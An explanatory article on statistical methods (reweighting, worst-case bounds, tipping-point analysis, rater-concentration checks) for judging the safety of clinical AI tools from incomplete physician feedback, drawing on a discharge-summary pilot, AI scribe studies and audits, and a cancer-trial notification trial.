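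The summary rated as likely to cause moderate harm correctly stated that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. But it left out that the nine-day course of treatment was already complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators reviewed the summary and concluded that it posed no risk.

The review was sensible, but a check that starts only when a physician reports harm has a form of verification bias. It can only lower the count of harms, because it removes false alarms but never finds a danger that the physician missed.

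Whether a summary received feedback depended heavily on whether the physician had used it. The researchers received feedback on 88 of the 219 used summaries (40.2 percent) and 12 of the 165 unused ones (7.3 percent). One early account of the pilot gives 40.2 percent as the overall response rate, but the 100 ratings cover only 26 percent of the discharges. The number of ratings that found no potential for harm was also 88, by coincidence. These ratings overlap with the 88 for used summaries but are not necessarily the same ones.

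All these percentages are based on one summary per discharge. The 100 ratings cover 8 percent of all 1,274 nightly drafts. Discharges are the better unit for judging safety, because most of the earlier drafts were out of date by the time the patient went home.

### Use as a trace of perceived quality

A physician's decision to use a draft summary is implicit feedback on its quality, because a good draft saves effort and a physician who opens a muddled one will probably write the summary from scratch. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* cites a study of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in which clinicians' decisions to use the drafts correlated strongly with quantitative metrics.

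Use is only loosely linked to a draft's quality, however. A physician may leave a good draft unused because they have already written the summary or never opened the email. The 11 physicians averaged 35 discharges each, so one who disliked the tool could account for about a fifth of the 165 unused drafts. A yes-or-no record of use also does not distinguish a draft that needed one changed word from one that needed a thorough rewrite.

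Even so, use has an advantage over the features available for ChatEHR, such as the clinician's role, because it depends partly on the draft itself. A clinician's role is the same whether the answer is good or bad, so reweighting by role would leave in place some of the selection on quality that reweighting by use can remove.

### Reweighting by use

Used summaries make up 57 percent of discharges but 88 percent of ratings. To restore the balance, each rating of a used summary has to represent 219 / 88 = 2.5 discharges, and each rating of an unused one 165 / 12 = 13.75. A form about an unused draft therefore counts 5.5 times as much as a form about a used draft. The estimate for all discharges is

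no-harm rate = 0.57 × (no-harm share of rated used summaries) + 0.43 × (no-harm share of rated unused summaries).

The pilot's headline results do not separate the harm ratings for used summaries from those for unused ones, so the two shares are unknown. The calculation can still be done for every possible split of the 12 ratings that indicated some potential for harm.

| Harm ratings on unused drafts | No harm, rated used | No harm, rated unused | Estimate for all discharges |
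|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 86.4% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 of 12 | 87.5% | 91.7% | 89% |
| 3 of 12 | 89.8% | 75.0% | 83% |
| 6 of 12 | 93.2% | 50.0% | 75% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 0% | 57% |

Each harm rating on an unused draft lowers the estimate by about three percentage points. If harm were unrelated to use, one or two of the 12 harm ratings would fall on unused drafts and the estimate would stay close to the raw 88 percent. Physicians presumably rejected worse drafts more often, which would put more of the 12 on unused drafts. The last row is very unlikely, because it requires every rated used draft to be harmless and every rated unused draft to be potentially harmful.

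The estimate would still be imprecise if we knew the split. Suppose physicians saw no potential for harm in nine of the 12 unused drafts they rated. Sampling error alone would then leave the true rate among all unused drafts anywhere from about 47 to 91 percent. Because unused drafts are 43 percent of all discharges, that range alone would spread the final estimate over about 19 percentage points.

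Reweighting also makes the doubtful assumption that, among unused drafts, the 12 with a rating resemble the 153 without one, and likewise among used drafts. A physician who has discarded a draft has little reason to fill in a form about it, except perhaps to report a fault. If most of the 12 forms reported faults for that reason, reweighting overcounts complaints and makes the tool look more dangerous than it is. Alternatively, physicians may have closed the worst drafts at once and sent forms only about drafts they had read carefully, in which case reweighting would make the tool look safer than it is.

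Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, expose such assumptions by calculating what a weighted estimate implies about the missing cases. In a US survey, 78.0 percent of the people who reported their employment status in 1991 had a job. The survey's official weights raised the estimate to 79.6 percent, which would be correct only if 86.7 percent of the nonrespondents had jobs. Other research, however, had found lower employment among people who dropped out of the survey.

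The same calculation can be applied to the pilot. If the 83 percent in the table's third row is correct, about 82 percent of the 284 unrated summaries had no potential for harm. A hospital can ask its physicians whether that figure is plausible, which is easier for them to judge than a set of weights.

### Worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds require no assumptions about the unrated summaries. If all 284 had some potential for harm, the no-harm rate would be 88 / 384, or 23 percent. If none did, it would be (88 + 284) / 384, or 97 percent. The bounds are 74 percentage points apart, which equals the unrated share of discharges.

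Horowitz and Manski trace such bounds to a 1954 review of the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, in which the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey used them to show how much nonresponse could have changed the results. For ratings from 1 to M, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) gives the width of the bounds as (M − 1) times the unrated share. On a five-point scale, the pilot's coverage would leave the average uncertain by almost three points out of a possible four.

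The table compares the two methods for each of the pilot's safety measures. The middle column covers every possible split of the ratings between used and unused drafts.

| Measure | Among 100 rated | Reweighted by use | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No potential for harm | 88% | 57–92% | 23–97% |
| Omissions | 25% | 16–51% | 7–80% |
| Inaccuracies | 20% | 13–48% | 5–79% |
| Hallucinations | 2% | 1–7% | 0.5–74% |

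Sampling error is small by comparison. A conventional 95 percent confidence interval around the 88 percent runs from about 80 to 93 percent, so it is 13 points wide, while the bounds are 74 points wide. Horowitz and Manski found the same pattern in their employment example and concluded that sampling error is usually the smaller problem unless the sample is quite small or nearly everyone responds.

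It is implausible that all 284 unrated summaries were potentially harmful. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* that bounds without further assumptions are often too wide to be useful when much of the data is missing. In one of their examples, 21 percent of outcomes are missing and the treatment truly raises the risk of an outcome by 17 percentage points, but the bounds run from a reduction of 7 points to an increase of 35.

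A hospital can narrow the bounds by making only the assumptions it finds credible. For example, it might assume that the 88 used summaries with ratings represent all 219 used ones, but assume nothing about the unrated drafts that physicians didn't use. The no-harm rate would then be between 52 and 97 percent, however the harm ratings were split between used and unused summaries. The lower bound more than doubles, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 153 unused drafts without ratings.

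Chen and colleagues narrow the bounds with an AI grader that need not be accurate. Suppose a language model compares every draft with the patient's notes and flags suspicious ones. Among the rated drafts, it flags nine of the 12 with potential for harm (75 percent) and 11 of the 88 without (12.5 percent). Among the unrated ones it flags 25 percent. If the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on rated and unrated drafts, the share h of unrated drafts with potential for harm must satisfy

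0.75 × h + 0.125 × (1 − h) = 0.25,

which gives h = 20 percent and a no-harm rate of 82 percent over all discharges. These flag counts are invented. With a weaker grader or a finer rating scale, the method may give a range instead of a single number. In the researchers' tests on real customer-service dialogues with partly simulated data, the ranges were about 89 percent narrower than without the AI measurements.

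The assumption about the grader's mistakes could fail in a hospital. If physicians mostly report glaring errors, and the grader also catches those most easily, the grader will catch fewer than 75 percent of the harmful drafts that nobody rated, and the estimate will be too favourable. The assumption is still weaker than the one behind reweighting, because it can hold even if physicians rate harmful drafts more or less often than harmless ones.

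Before the pilot, Grolleau and colleagues at Stanford tested a possible grader for the drafts. Physicians name three key facts for each patient, and ten language models vote on whether the draft includes them. The vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians somewhat more closely than a single physician did. The researchers planned to use this grader for safety monitoring during the pilot, but the main safety results come from the physicians' forms.

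### How bad the unrated drafts would have to be

A tipping-point analysis measures how bad the missing cases would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The analyst states the conclusion as a number, assumes the missing cases are worse and worse until the conclusion no longer holds, and then judges whether cases that bad are plausible.

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that at least 80 percent of all 384 drafts had no potential for harm. At most 76 drafts could then be potentially harmful, and the rated drafts already account for 12. The claim is therefore false if more than 64 of the 284 unrated drafts were potentially harmful. That is a rate of 23 percent, 1.9 times the rate among rated drafts.

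| Claimed no-harm rate, all drafts | Claim fails if harm potential among unrated drafts exceeds | Multiple of the rate among rated drafts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% | 16% | 1.3 |
| At least 80% | 23% | 1.9 |
| At least 75% | 30% | 2.5 |
| At least 50% | 63% | 5.3 |

The claim that most drafts were harmless is robust, because it would be false only if the unrated drafts were more than five times as likely to be potentially harmful as the rated ones. The 85 percent figure could easily be wrong, because physicians rejected 54 percent of the unrated drafts but only 12 percent of the rated ones. It would not be surprising if the unrated drafts were a third more likely to be potentially harmful.

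The analysis can also treat used and unused drafts separately. If 12 percent of the unrated used drafts had potential for harm, the same share as in the whole rated set, the 80 percent claim would fail only if more than about 32 percent of the unrated unused drafts did. Clinical trials also search for combinations of assumptions that would overturn a result. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes how the analysis plan for two trials, evoke and evoke+, penalises the values filled in for missing patients until the trial's conclusion changes.

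Rubinstein and colleagues divide missing outcomes into those missing for reasons related to the outcome and those missing for other reasons. Under a simplified version for the pilot, most physicians would have skipped the form because they were busy, and their drafts would resemble the rated ones. A few would have skipped it because the draft was bad. If every draft in this second group were potentially harmful, about 35 of them, or 12 percent of the unrated drafts, would lower the no-harm rate to 80 percent.

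Tipping-point analysis needs little more than arithmetic in a case like this, but researchers rarely report it. Eriksson (2026), in *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, reviewed 61 studies that used patients' own reports of their health, and none reported a tipping-point analysis. Eriksson also simulated a registry in which whether patients stopped responding depended partly on their unseen scores. The true benefit of treatment was 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. The unweighted estimate was 1.21 and the reweighted estimates were 1.22 and 1.23, so reweighting did not bring the estimate closer to the true value. The difference from 0.8 was within the margin of error, but the example shows why a stable estimate after reweighting is weak reassurance.

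### The case for the researchers' conclusion

The researchers concluded that tools of this kind may enter clinical care with minimal safety risk. Their case is stronger than it looks from the wide bounds, because a draft that the physician discards poses little direct risk to patients. The relevant group for patient safety is the 219 used summaries, of which 40 percent were rated. Whatever the missing split, between 76 and 88 of the 88 rated summaries in that group (86 to 100 percent) had no potential for harm. The wide reweighted range matters more for judging how well the tool writes drafts.

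The harm ratings also describe what would happen if the text were not edited, but physicians reviewed it before signing. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Reviewers still miss some errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing the patient had never received. Five of six physicians removed the false statement, but the least experienced one left it in. The pilot's users were all attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for the patient, so they were probably better than trainees at noticing such errors.

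A study of randomly chosen cases also makes it unlikely that most of MedAgentBrief's unrated drafts had serious potential for harm. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco compared AI and human summaries of 100 randomly selected hospital stays without knowing which was which. The AI summaries contained more errors, with an average of 2.91 against 1.82 for the human ones. Their average potential for harm was also higher, at 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7, but only one AI summary scored 4 or higher. The study tested a different system and included only stays of three to six days, so its results cannot replace the missing ratings.

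The comparison gives reason to doubt the pilot's error counts. Reviewers in San Francisco, who were assigned to look for errors, found almost three per AI summary. In the pilot, physicians reported no omission, inaccuracy or hallucination in at least 53 of the 100 rated summaries. MedAgentBrief may have made fewer errors, since it used a newer model and a more careful method. Physicians with patients waiting probably also reported a smaller share of the errors present.

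Omissions are especially easy to miss because nothing on the page points to them. April Liang, a Stanford hospitalist and one of the researchers, told Stanford University that the drafts helped most with complex patients whom she first met shortly before discharge. One draft drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but mattered for later care. A physician who relies on a draft to learn about a patient is less able to notice what it leaves out, so a rating of "harmless" may reflect the physician's limited knowledge of the patient.

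In the pilot's one direct comparison between physicians' impressions and the records, physicians believed that the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the time logs showed savings of three minutes at best. Stanford's researchers think that checking a draft felt like less effort than writing one. This discrepancy is a reason to check some of the harm ratings against patients' records, though it doesn't prove that the ratings were too generous.

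The small number of physicians also limits the evidence. The 100 ratings came from at most 11 people, so they carry less information than 100 independent opinions, and one lenient or strict rater could shift the result. But a team can easily follow up with 11 people. Ten of them completed the surveys about workload and burnout both before and after the pilot, so they were willing to answer when the researchers asked them directly. They might also have agreed to rate a few randomly chosen unrated drafts, and Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) show how to combine such a follow-up sample with worst-case bounds.

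Even a perfect random sample of 100 summaries would provide little information about rare, serious harm. If nine of the 384 drafts could have caused severe harm, such a sample would have missed all nine about 6 percent of the time.

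## AI scribes: what clinicians reported and what audits found

MedAgentBrief had only 11 users, but even when hundreds of clinicians use a tool, a handful may supply most of the feedback, and the total number of comments doesn't show whether they did.

An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the visit note, which the clinician edits and signs. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco typed into Abridge's scribe app for outpatient visits between June 2024 and October 2025. The 470 physicians who used the scribe commented on 467 of 50,123 encounters, or 0.93 percent. All the comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151.

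Physicians at UCSF choose whether to use a scribe, so the comments also leave out those who gave up on it. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine, says in Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) that about 70 percent of UCSF's physicians use one. Some of the others tried a scribe, caught errors and decided they couldn't trust it. Physicians who stop using a scribe for that reason also stop commenting when they have the most to complain about.

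### What the comments were about

Dai and colleagues sorted the comments by topic. They turned each comment into an embedding, used a program called BERTopic to group comments with similar embeddings, then read each group and named its topic. After the first round, they removed 77 comments from groups unrelated to safety, such as praise and fragments like "Hi". Grouping the remaining 390 again separated the types of error more clearly.

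| Topic | Comments | Share of 390 |
|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 72 | 18.5% |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, names and pronouns | 61 | 15.6% |
| Missing or wrong accounts of discussions, for example about surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements or histories attributed to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |
| Gaps and disorder in the assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% |
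| Errors in the history of the illness or in the plan | 28 | 7.2% |

The researchers call all 390 comments safety-related, which is generous because some are complaints about formatting and overly formal language. The comments about medication are more worrying. They describe misspelled drug names, wrong doses and instructions too vague for a patient who has to reduce a drug gradually.

Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at UCSF and took part in the study, described one such error at a workshop in April 2026. According to Yazdany's slides, published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*, a patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and the decision was to stop the drug, but the scribe's note read "Continue tacrolimus."

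The 72 medication comments amount to one for every 700 encounters, but this is not the rate of medication errors. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signals that safety problems exist and do not estimate how common those problems are.

Physicians who wrote feedback in the app mostly described faults, but responses to a survey at UCSF were more balanced. The survey collected 428 responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used scribes from other companies. Some described invented diagnoses and heavy editing, while others praised accurate notes that needed few changes.

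### Testing whether a few raters dominate

The physician with 151 comments wrote 32 percent of the total. One way to measure this concentration is to square each person's share of the comments, add the squares and divide 1 by the sum. If 55 physicians had commented equally often, the result would be 55. With this physician's share, it is at most nine, so the comments are at least as concentrated as if nine people had written equal numbers.

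The safety-related comments were probably even more concentrated. In one analysis, Dai and colleagues kept at most ten of them per physician. The cap affected five physicians and left 101 comments, 50 from those five and 51 from everyone else. If the analysis covers the same period as the main results, the five wrote 339 of the original 390 comments, or 87 percent.

The sleep-medicine group shows how this can mislead. Dai and colleagues attribute the group to one sleep specialist who commented very often, for instance when a note lacked a sleep centre's phone number. The comments show that problems occurred in that field, but a manager can't conclude from the table that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine, because other specialists may have had just as many problems and reported none.

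A hospital can check for this kind of dominance in several ways. Suppose 11 clinicians write 100 comments, and the hospital wants to know what share are about medication. One clinician writes 50 comments, 40 of them about medication. The other ten write five each, and five of their 50 comments are about medication.

| Method | Share about medication |
|---|---|
| Count every comment equally | 45% |
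| Drop the top rater | 10% |
| Average by clinician | 16% |
| Fit a model with clinician effects | 19% |

Dropping the top rater is the quickest test. Here the share falls from 45 to 10 percent, so the original figure mostly reflected one person's feedback. To average by clinician, the hospital calculates the share for each clinician (80 percent for the top rater and an average of 10 percent for the rest) and takes the mean of the 11 results. A clinician who left one comment then counts as much as one who left 50, which makes the average unstable.

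A model with clinician effects is a compromise. It assumes that each clinician has a personal tendency to raise a topic, and it estimates how much these tendencies vary. In its simplest form, each clinician's average has the weight

1 / (τ² + σ² / n),

where n is the clinician's number of comments, τ² is the variance of the tendencies between clinicians, and σ² is the variance of single comments around a clinician's own tendency. If clinicians do not differ, τ² is zero and every comment counts equally. If they differ a great deal, every clinician counts almost equally. The table uses τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.10, which gives the top rater 1.4 times the weight of a colleague with five comments, although that person wrote ten times as many. For yes-or-no outcomes like this one, analysts usually fit a logistic version.

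The published UCSF counts don't break down the top rater's 151 safety comments by topic. Removing those comments would reduce the medication share to zero if they included all 72 medication comments, or raise it to 30 percent if they included none. In the analysis with the cap, medication errors made up 21 of the 101 remaining comments (21 percent). The program had regrouped the comments, so the topics are not identical, but the medication problem does not seem to depend on a few prolific writers.

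Dai and colleagues considered the cap a failure because it neither made the groups more coherent nor removed the sleep-medicine topic. This may be because they kept each prolific physician's ten most typical comments, meaning those closest to the average of that person's embeddings. For a sleep specialist, those comments are presumably about sleep.

If only one sleep specialist comments, even a more elaborate model cannot separate the effect of the specialty from the effect of the person. The hospital would need comments from a second sleep specialist, or a review of sleep-clinic notes, to tell whether the scribe performs poorly in sleep medicine. None of these methods helps with the 415 physicians who wrote nothing.

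Prolific commenters are still useful. A single credible report that a scribe reversed a decision about tacrolimus in the note is enough reason to investigate, whoever sent it. Their frequent reporting becomes a problem only when a hospital treats the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens.

### A pilot in which physicians agreed to review their drafts

The University of California, Davis asked physicians to review drafts whether or not they had noticed a problem. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot in July and August 2024, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. All had volunteered and agreed to assess ten of their own drafts on each of two days. Entering an assessment took a median of 38 seconds.

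The form asked about four kinds of error:

- **Accidental inclusion:** something from the conversation that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person.
- **Accidental omission:** information that the physician would have included if writing without the scribe.
- **Hallucination:** inaccurate information that nobody had mentioned.
- **Bias:** content or gaps that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients.

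For each error, the physician rated the potential harm if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

Physicians assessed 356 notes and reported omissions in 18 percent, hallucinations in 11.5 percent, accidental inclusions in 9.3 percent and bias in 1.1 percent. In 19 notes (5.3 percent), they rated at least one error 4 or 5. One of these drafts told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Given sampling error, the true share of such notes could be from about 3 to 8 percent.

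The 5.3 percent figure depends on how serious individual physicians judged each error to be. One draft wrongly stated that a patient was on methadone, an opioid, but the physician rated the error 3, so it does not count as serious. Counting every error rated at least 1 raises the share of notes with an error to 32 percent.

Response was also selective in the pilot. If all 31 physicians had reviewed 20 drafts each, the team would have received 620 assessments, but it received 57 percent of that number despite repeated reminders. The median physician reviewed 11 drafts, and the only endocrinologist reviewed none. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the missing reviews could have biased the results, as could the use of volunteers who were early adopters. Still, a physician who reviewed a draft and reported no error provided evidence about that draft, whereas a missing comment at UCSF might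 only mean that the physician was busy.

### An audit of three scribes on the same consultations

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited every note in a fixed collection, so clinicians didn't choose which notes were assessed. They ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were 57 between British doctors and actors playing patients, 45 simulated American visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. None involved real patients. One scribe worked from written transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, in different formats, while the other two worked from recordings.

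AI models did most of the checking:

1. A model searched every note 12 times for possible errors by comparing it with the transcript. It looked for a specific kind of mistake in 11 of the searches and for anything else in the last. This produced 13,678 candidates.
2. The same model discarded candidates that it considered unimportant, leaving 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies tried to refute each remaining candidate. Their instructions were to reject it if there was any defensible reason to do so.
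4. If they disagreed, a third model decided.

An error in this audit is therefore a discrepancy between note and transcript that the models rated as important and for which they found no acceptable explanation. The models confirmed 618 findings, but many repeated the same mistake, so the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors. There were 177 notes with at least one finding, or 31.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6).

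Some errors would be hard to spot in a signed note. Two of the scribes listed physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. That entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which might have supplied missing names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8 percent. The share also depended on the consultations chosen, at 43 percent for the British recordings and 14 to 18 percent for the researchers' own scenarios.

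The instructions to the checking models mattered far more. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes and compared the results under different standards.

| Who reviewed the candidates, and how | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|
| The stricter model, told to refute | 27.8% |
| The more lenient model, told to refute | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 27.8% |
| The stricter model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

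The same notes can therefore have an error rate of 28 or 97 percent, depending on the standard. To see whether clinicians agreed with the strict standard, the researchers showed two of them an unlabeled mix of confirmed and rejected candidate errors. One clinician was an author of the study and the other was independent. They accepted 32 of the 33 confirmed candidates but also all 13 rejected ones, so the strict standard probably misses errors that clinicians would want to fix. However, because they accepted 45 of the 46 candidates, they may simply tend to agree with whatever they are shown.

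Fox and colleagues work at a company that sells AI evaluation tools, which gives them an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. But they published their prompts and findings, so others can repeat the audit on different scribes or with a different standard.

### Why the comment rate cannot be subtracted from the audit rate

If 31.3 percent of notes contain an error and physicians comment on 0.93 percent, it might seem that about 30 percent of notes contain an error that nobody reported. This subtraction would be wrong, because the numbers describe different things:

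| | UCSF comments | UC Davis pilot | Audit of three scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Abridge | One scribe, not named | Three scribes, not named |
| Setting | Real outpatient visits | Real outpatient visits | Recorded, simulated or invented consultations |
| Period | 2024–2025 | Summer 2024 | Summer 2026 |
| What counts | Any written comment, including praise | An error in the physician's judgement | A discrepancy that survives attempts to refute it |
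| Result | 0.93% of encounters | 5.3% of notes with a serious error | 31.3% of notes with an error |

Changing only the standard would move the supposedly unreported share from about 27 to 96 percent. The audit's 31.3 percent is close to the 32 percent of Davis notes with an error rated at least 1, but this is a coincidence. Davis physicians could report an omission because they would have included the information themselves, while the checking models could reject the same complaint as a matter of taste.

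UCSF and Davis can be loosely compared because physicians at both judged drafts from their own real visits. Davis physicians who had agreed to review drafts found an error in about a third of them. At UCSF, where commenting was optional, physicians left safety-related comments on 0.8 percent of encounters. The scribes may have differed in quality, but probably not by a factor of 40, so most of the gap is likely due to whether physicians were asked to review the drafts. To learn what share of errors physicians report, a hospital would have to audit a random sample of its own notes and check which ones physicians had commented on.

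### Omissions that nobody notices

Clinicians are more likely to miss some kinds of error than others, which distorts what they comment on as well as how often they comment. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had medical residents act out scripts of 11 real outpatient visits and used two commercial scribes to draft the notes. The residents then checked the 44 drafts and found 127 errors. Omissions made up 83 percent of one product's errors and 54 percent of the other's.

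As Biro and colleagues explain, a physician can recognise a false statement on the page but has to recall an omitted detail from the conversation. The residents had just read the script aloud, but a physician who reviews notes at the end of a clinic has seen several other patients since the visit. At Davis, the median delay between visit and review was 3.9 hours, and for a quarter of the notes it was more than 21 hours. The figure of 18 percent for notes with omissions is therefore probably too low.

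Suppose an AI scribe makes 100 omissions and 50 false statements. If physicians notice a fifth of the omissions and three fifths of the false statements, and report the same share of each type they notice, omissions will make up 67 percent of the errors but only 40 percent of the reports. A vendor that set its priorities by those reports would work on false statements first, even though omissions were twice as common.

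Physicians at UCSF did report some omissions, such as phone numbers for sleep centres and accounts of the risks of surgery. Specialists expect to find these in almost every note of a certain kind, so their absence stands out. Specialists have no such reason to expect a symptom that one patient mentioned in passing, such as breathlessness, the example Sorin and Klang (2026) give in *AI Scribe Safety*. If the note leaves it out, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it, and later notes, referrals and AI summaries can repeat the omission.

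Automated checks also have trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the companion paper to the audit of three scribes, tested language models that compare a note with its transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. Detection of omissions improved when a model listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 37 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the complete ones.

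This weakness may also affect the audit's figures. Omissions account for 23 percent of its findings, far less than in the study by Biro and colleagues. The checking models confirmed 6 percent of possible omissions, compared with 25 percent of possible fabrications. Whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgement, so a model told to refute possible omissions can nearly always find a reason. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A physician who doesn't find a drug in the medication list might still call that an omission.

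### What edits reveal and what they miss

Edits to scribe drafts are a form of implicit feedback. At Davis, the vendor counted the words that physicians added, replaced or deleted and divided by the length of the final note. The median was 9 percent, and physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9 percent) unedited. Implicit feedback can also be incomplete. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply these figures for only 13 percent of the pilot's notes, and for none in dermatology, gynaecology or endocrinology.

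The amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors a draft contained. Individual physicians changed an average of between 1.9 and 69.3 percent of the words. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34 percent, about four times as much as the family physicians. Yet they raised no concerns about the 26 drafts they assessed, while at least one family physician's draft contained three or more of the four kinds of error. The specialists may have edited more because they preferred a different style.

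| What the physician does | What the edit record shows | What a manager might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Changes "continue" to "stop" before the name of a drug | One word changed | The draft was almost perfect |
| Turns accurate paragraphs into bullet points | Many words changed | The draft was poor |
| Adds a test result that arrived after the visit | New clinical content | The scribe left something out |
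| Signs without noticing an omission | No change | The draft was perfect |

Reading the edits is more informative than counting words. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) analysed 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 passages and recorded what each was about. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40 percent of passages, symptoms in 30 percent, medication in 27 percent and diagnoses in 26 percent. Changes of terminology or tone were much less common.

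Tests and orders were the most frequent subject of these edits, but they have no separate group among the UCSF comments. Physicians may fix such details without thinking them worth reporting, although the hospitals and methods differ too much to be sure.

Even a change to clinical content does not prove that the draft was wrong. Some clinicians at Irvine replaced the brand name Lexapro with the generic name, escitalopram. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to", which may have corrected an overconfident draft or reflected the clinician's caution. Guo and colleagues compared the drafts with the final notes, without recordings, and did not check whether either version was correct. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians gave legal and workflow reasons for their edits as well as clinical ones.

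Physicians also add information that was missing from the scribe's input. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 encounters in which clinicians had used a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the input did not support, such as an observation that nobody had said aloud. A hospital that counts every such addition as an omission by the scribe will blame the scribe for leaving out information it never received.

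Jeong and colleagues, several of whom work at Abridge, propose a way to sort the edits. A language model splits each revision into changes that each serve one purpose. It then labels each change by whether it alters clinical content, whether the input supports it, and whether it reflects personal taste. They developed the method to select training data, but a hospital could use the same labels for monitoring. Changes to clinical content that the recording supports are the most likely to be corrections of real errors. A clinician could check a sample of the labels.

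Sorting cannot recover errors that nobody corrected. Some clinicians use only the sections of a draft that they trust. Yazdany, for example, never uses the scribe's assessment and plan, because writing that section is part of thinking through a case. If the software records edits only in the sections that clinicians insert into the note, the data will omit the sections they trust least.

An unedited note is especially ambiguous, because the draft may have been good or the physician may not have read it. Wachter told Medical Economics that UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it, and that nobody stays fully attentive after 49 perfect notes in a row. If serious errors were as common in the unedited Davis drafts as in those that physicians assessed, about eight in every 1,000 notes would have gone into the record with a serious error. The real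 number could be lower, because physicians are more likely to edit a draft when they see a serious error, or higher, because an edited note may still contain errors that the physician missed.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time, so that a hospital can notice when physicians become less vigilant. But a decline in editing could equally mean that the drafts have improved. To tell the difference, the hospital would need to compare some signed notes with recordings of the visits. If the signed notes contain more errors than before, physicians are probably reading the drafts less carefully; otherwise, the scribe has probably improved.

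## Cancer-progression emails: one survey with three response rates

A response rate depends on what a hospital counts. Physicians at UCSF commented on fewer than 1 percent of encounters where they used an AI scribe, but about 12 percent of them commented at least once. For one survey at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, the published counts give response rates of 12, 19 and 50 percent.

The survey was part of a randomized trial reported in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025). The trial tested whether AI could get more cancer patients into clinical trials by alerting their oncologists when it detected that the cancer had progressed.

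### How the emails worked

Many new cancer drugs target specific genetic changes, so trials of these drugs accept only patients whose tumours have those changes. Dana-Farber's MatchMiner software finds such patients by comparing tumour DNA results with the trials' requirements, but many of them don't need a new treatment yet. In the talk *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, Kehl (2025), one of the trial's researchers, explains that doctors ignored earlier alerts, which mostly concerned patients like these.

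The researchers therefore used two AI models to look for patients who were about to need a new treatment. Each day the models processed radiologists' new reports on the patients' scans. One model estimated the probability that a report described progressive disease, meaning the cancer had grown or spread. The other estimated the probability that the patient would start a new systemic therapy, such as chemotherapy, within 30 days. It combined each report with information from the patient's earlier reports and the time between them to account for the course of the disease.

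If both probabilities exceeded preset cutoffs within the same week, the system emailed the patient's physician a list of matching trials two to three days after the scan. It then sent no more emails about that patient for 60 days. Each email included a short survey and opt-out links.

Mazor and colleagues randomly assigned a third of 20,707 adults with solid tumours to a control group without emails and the rest to an email group. For half of the email group, a research assistant first read each patient's record and withheld unsuitable emails. The trial ran from January 2023 to June 2024.

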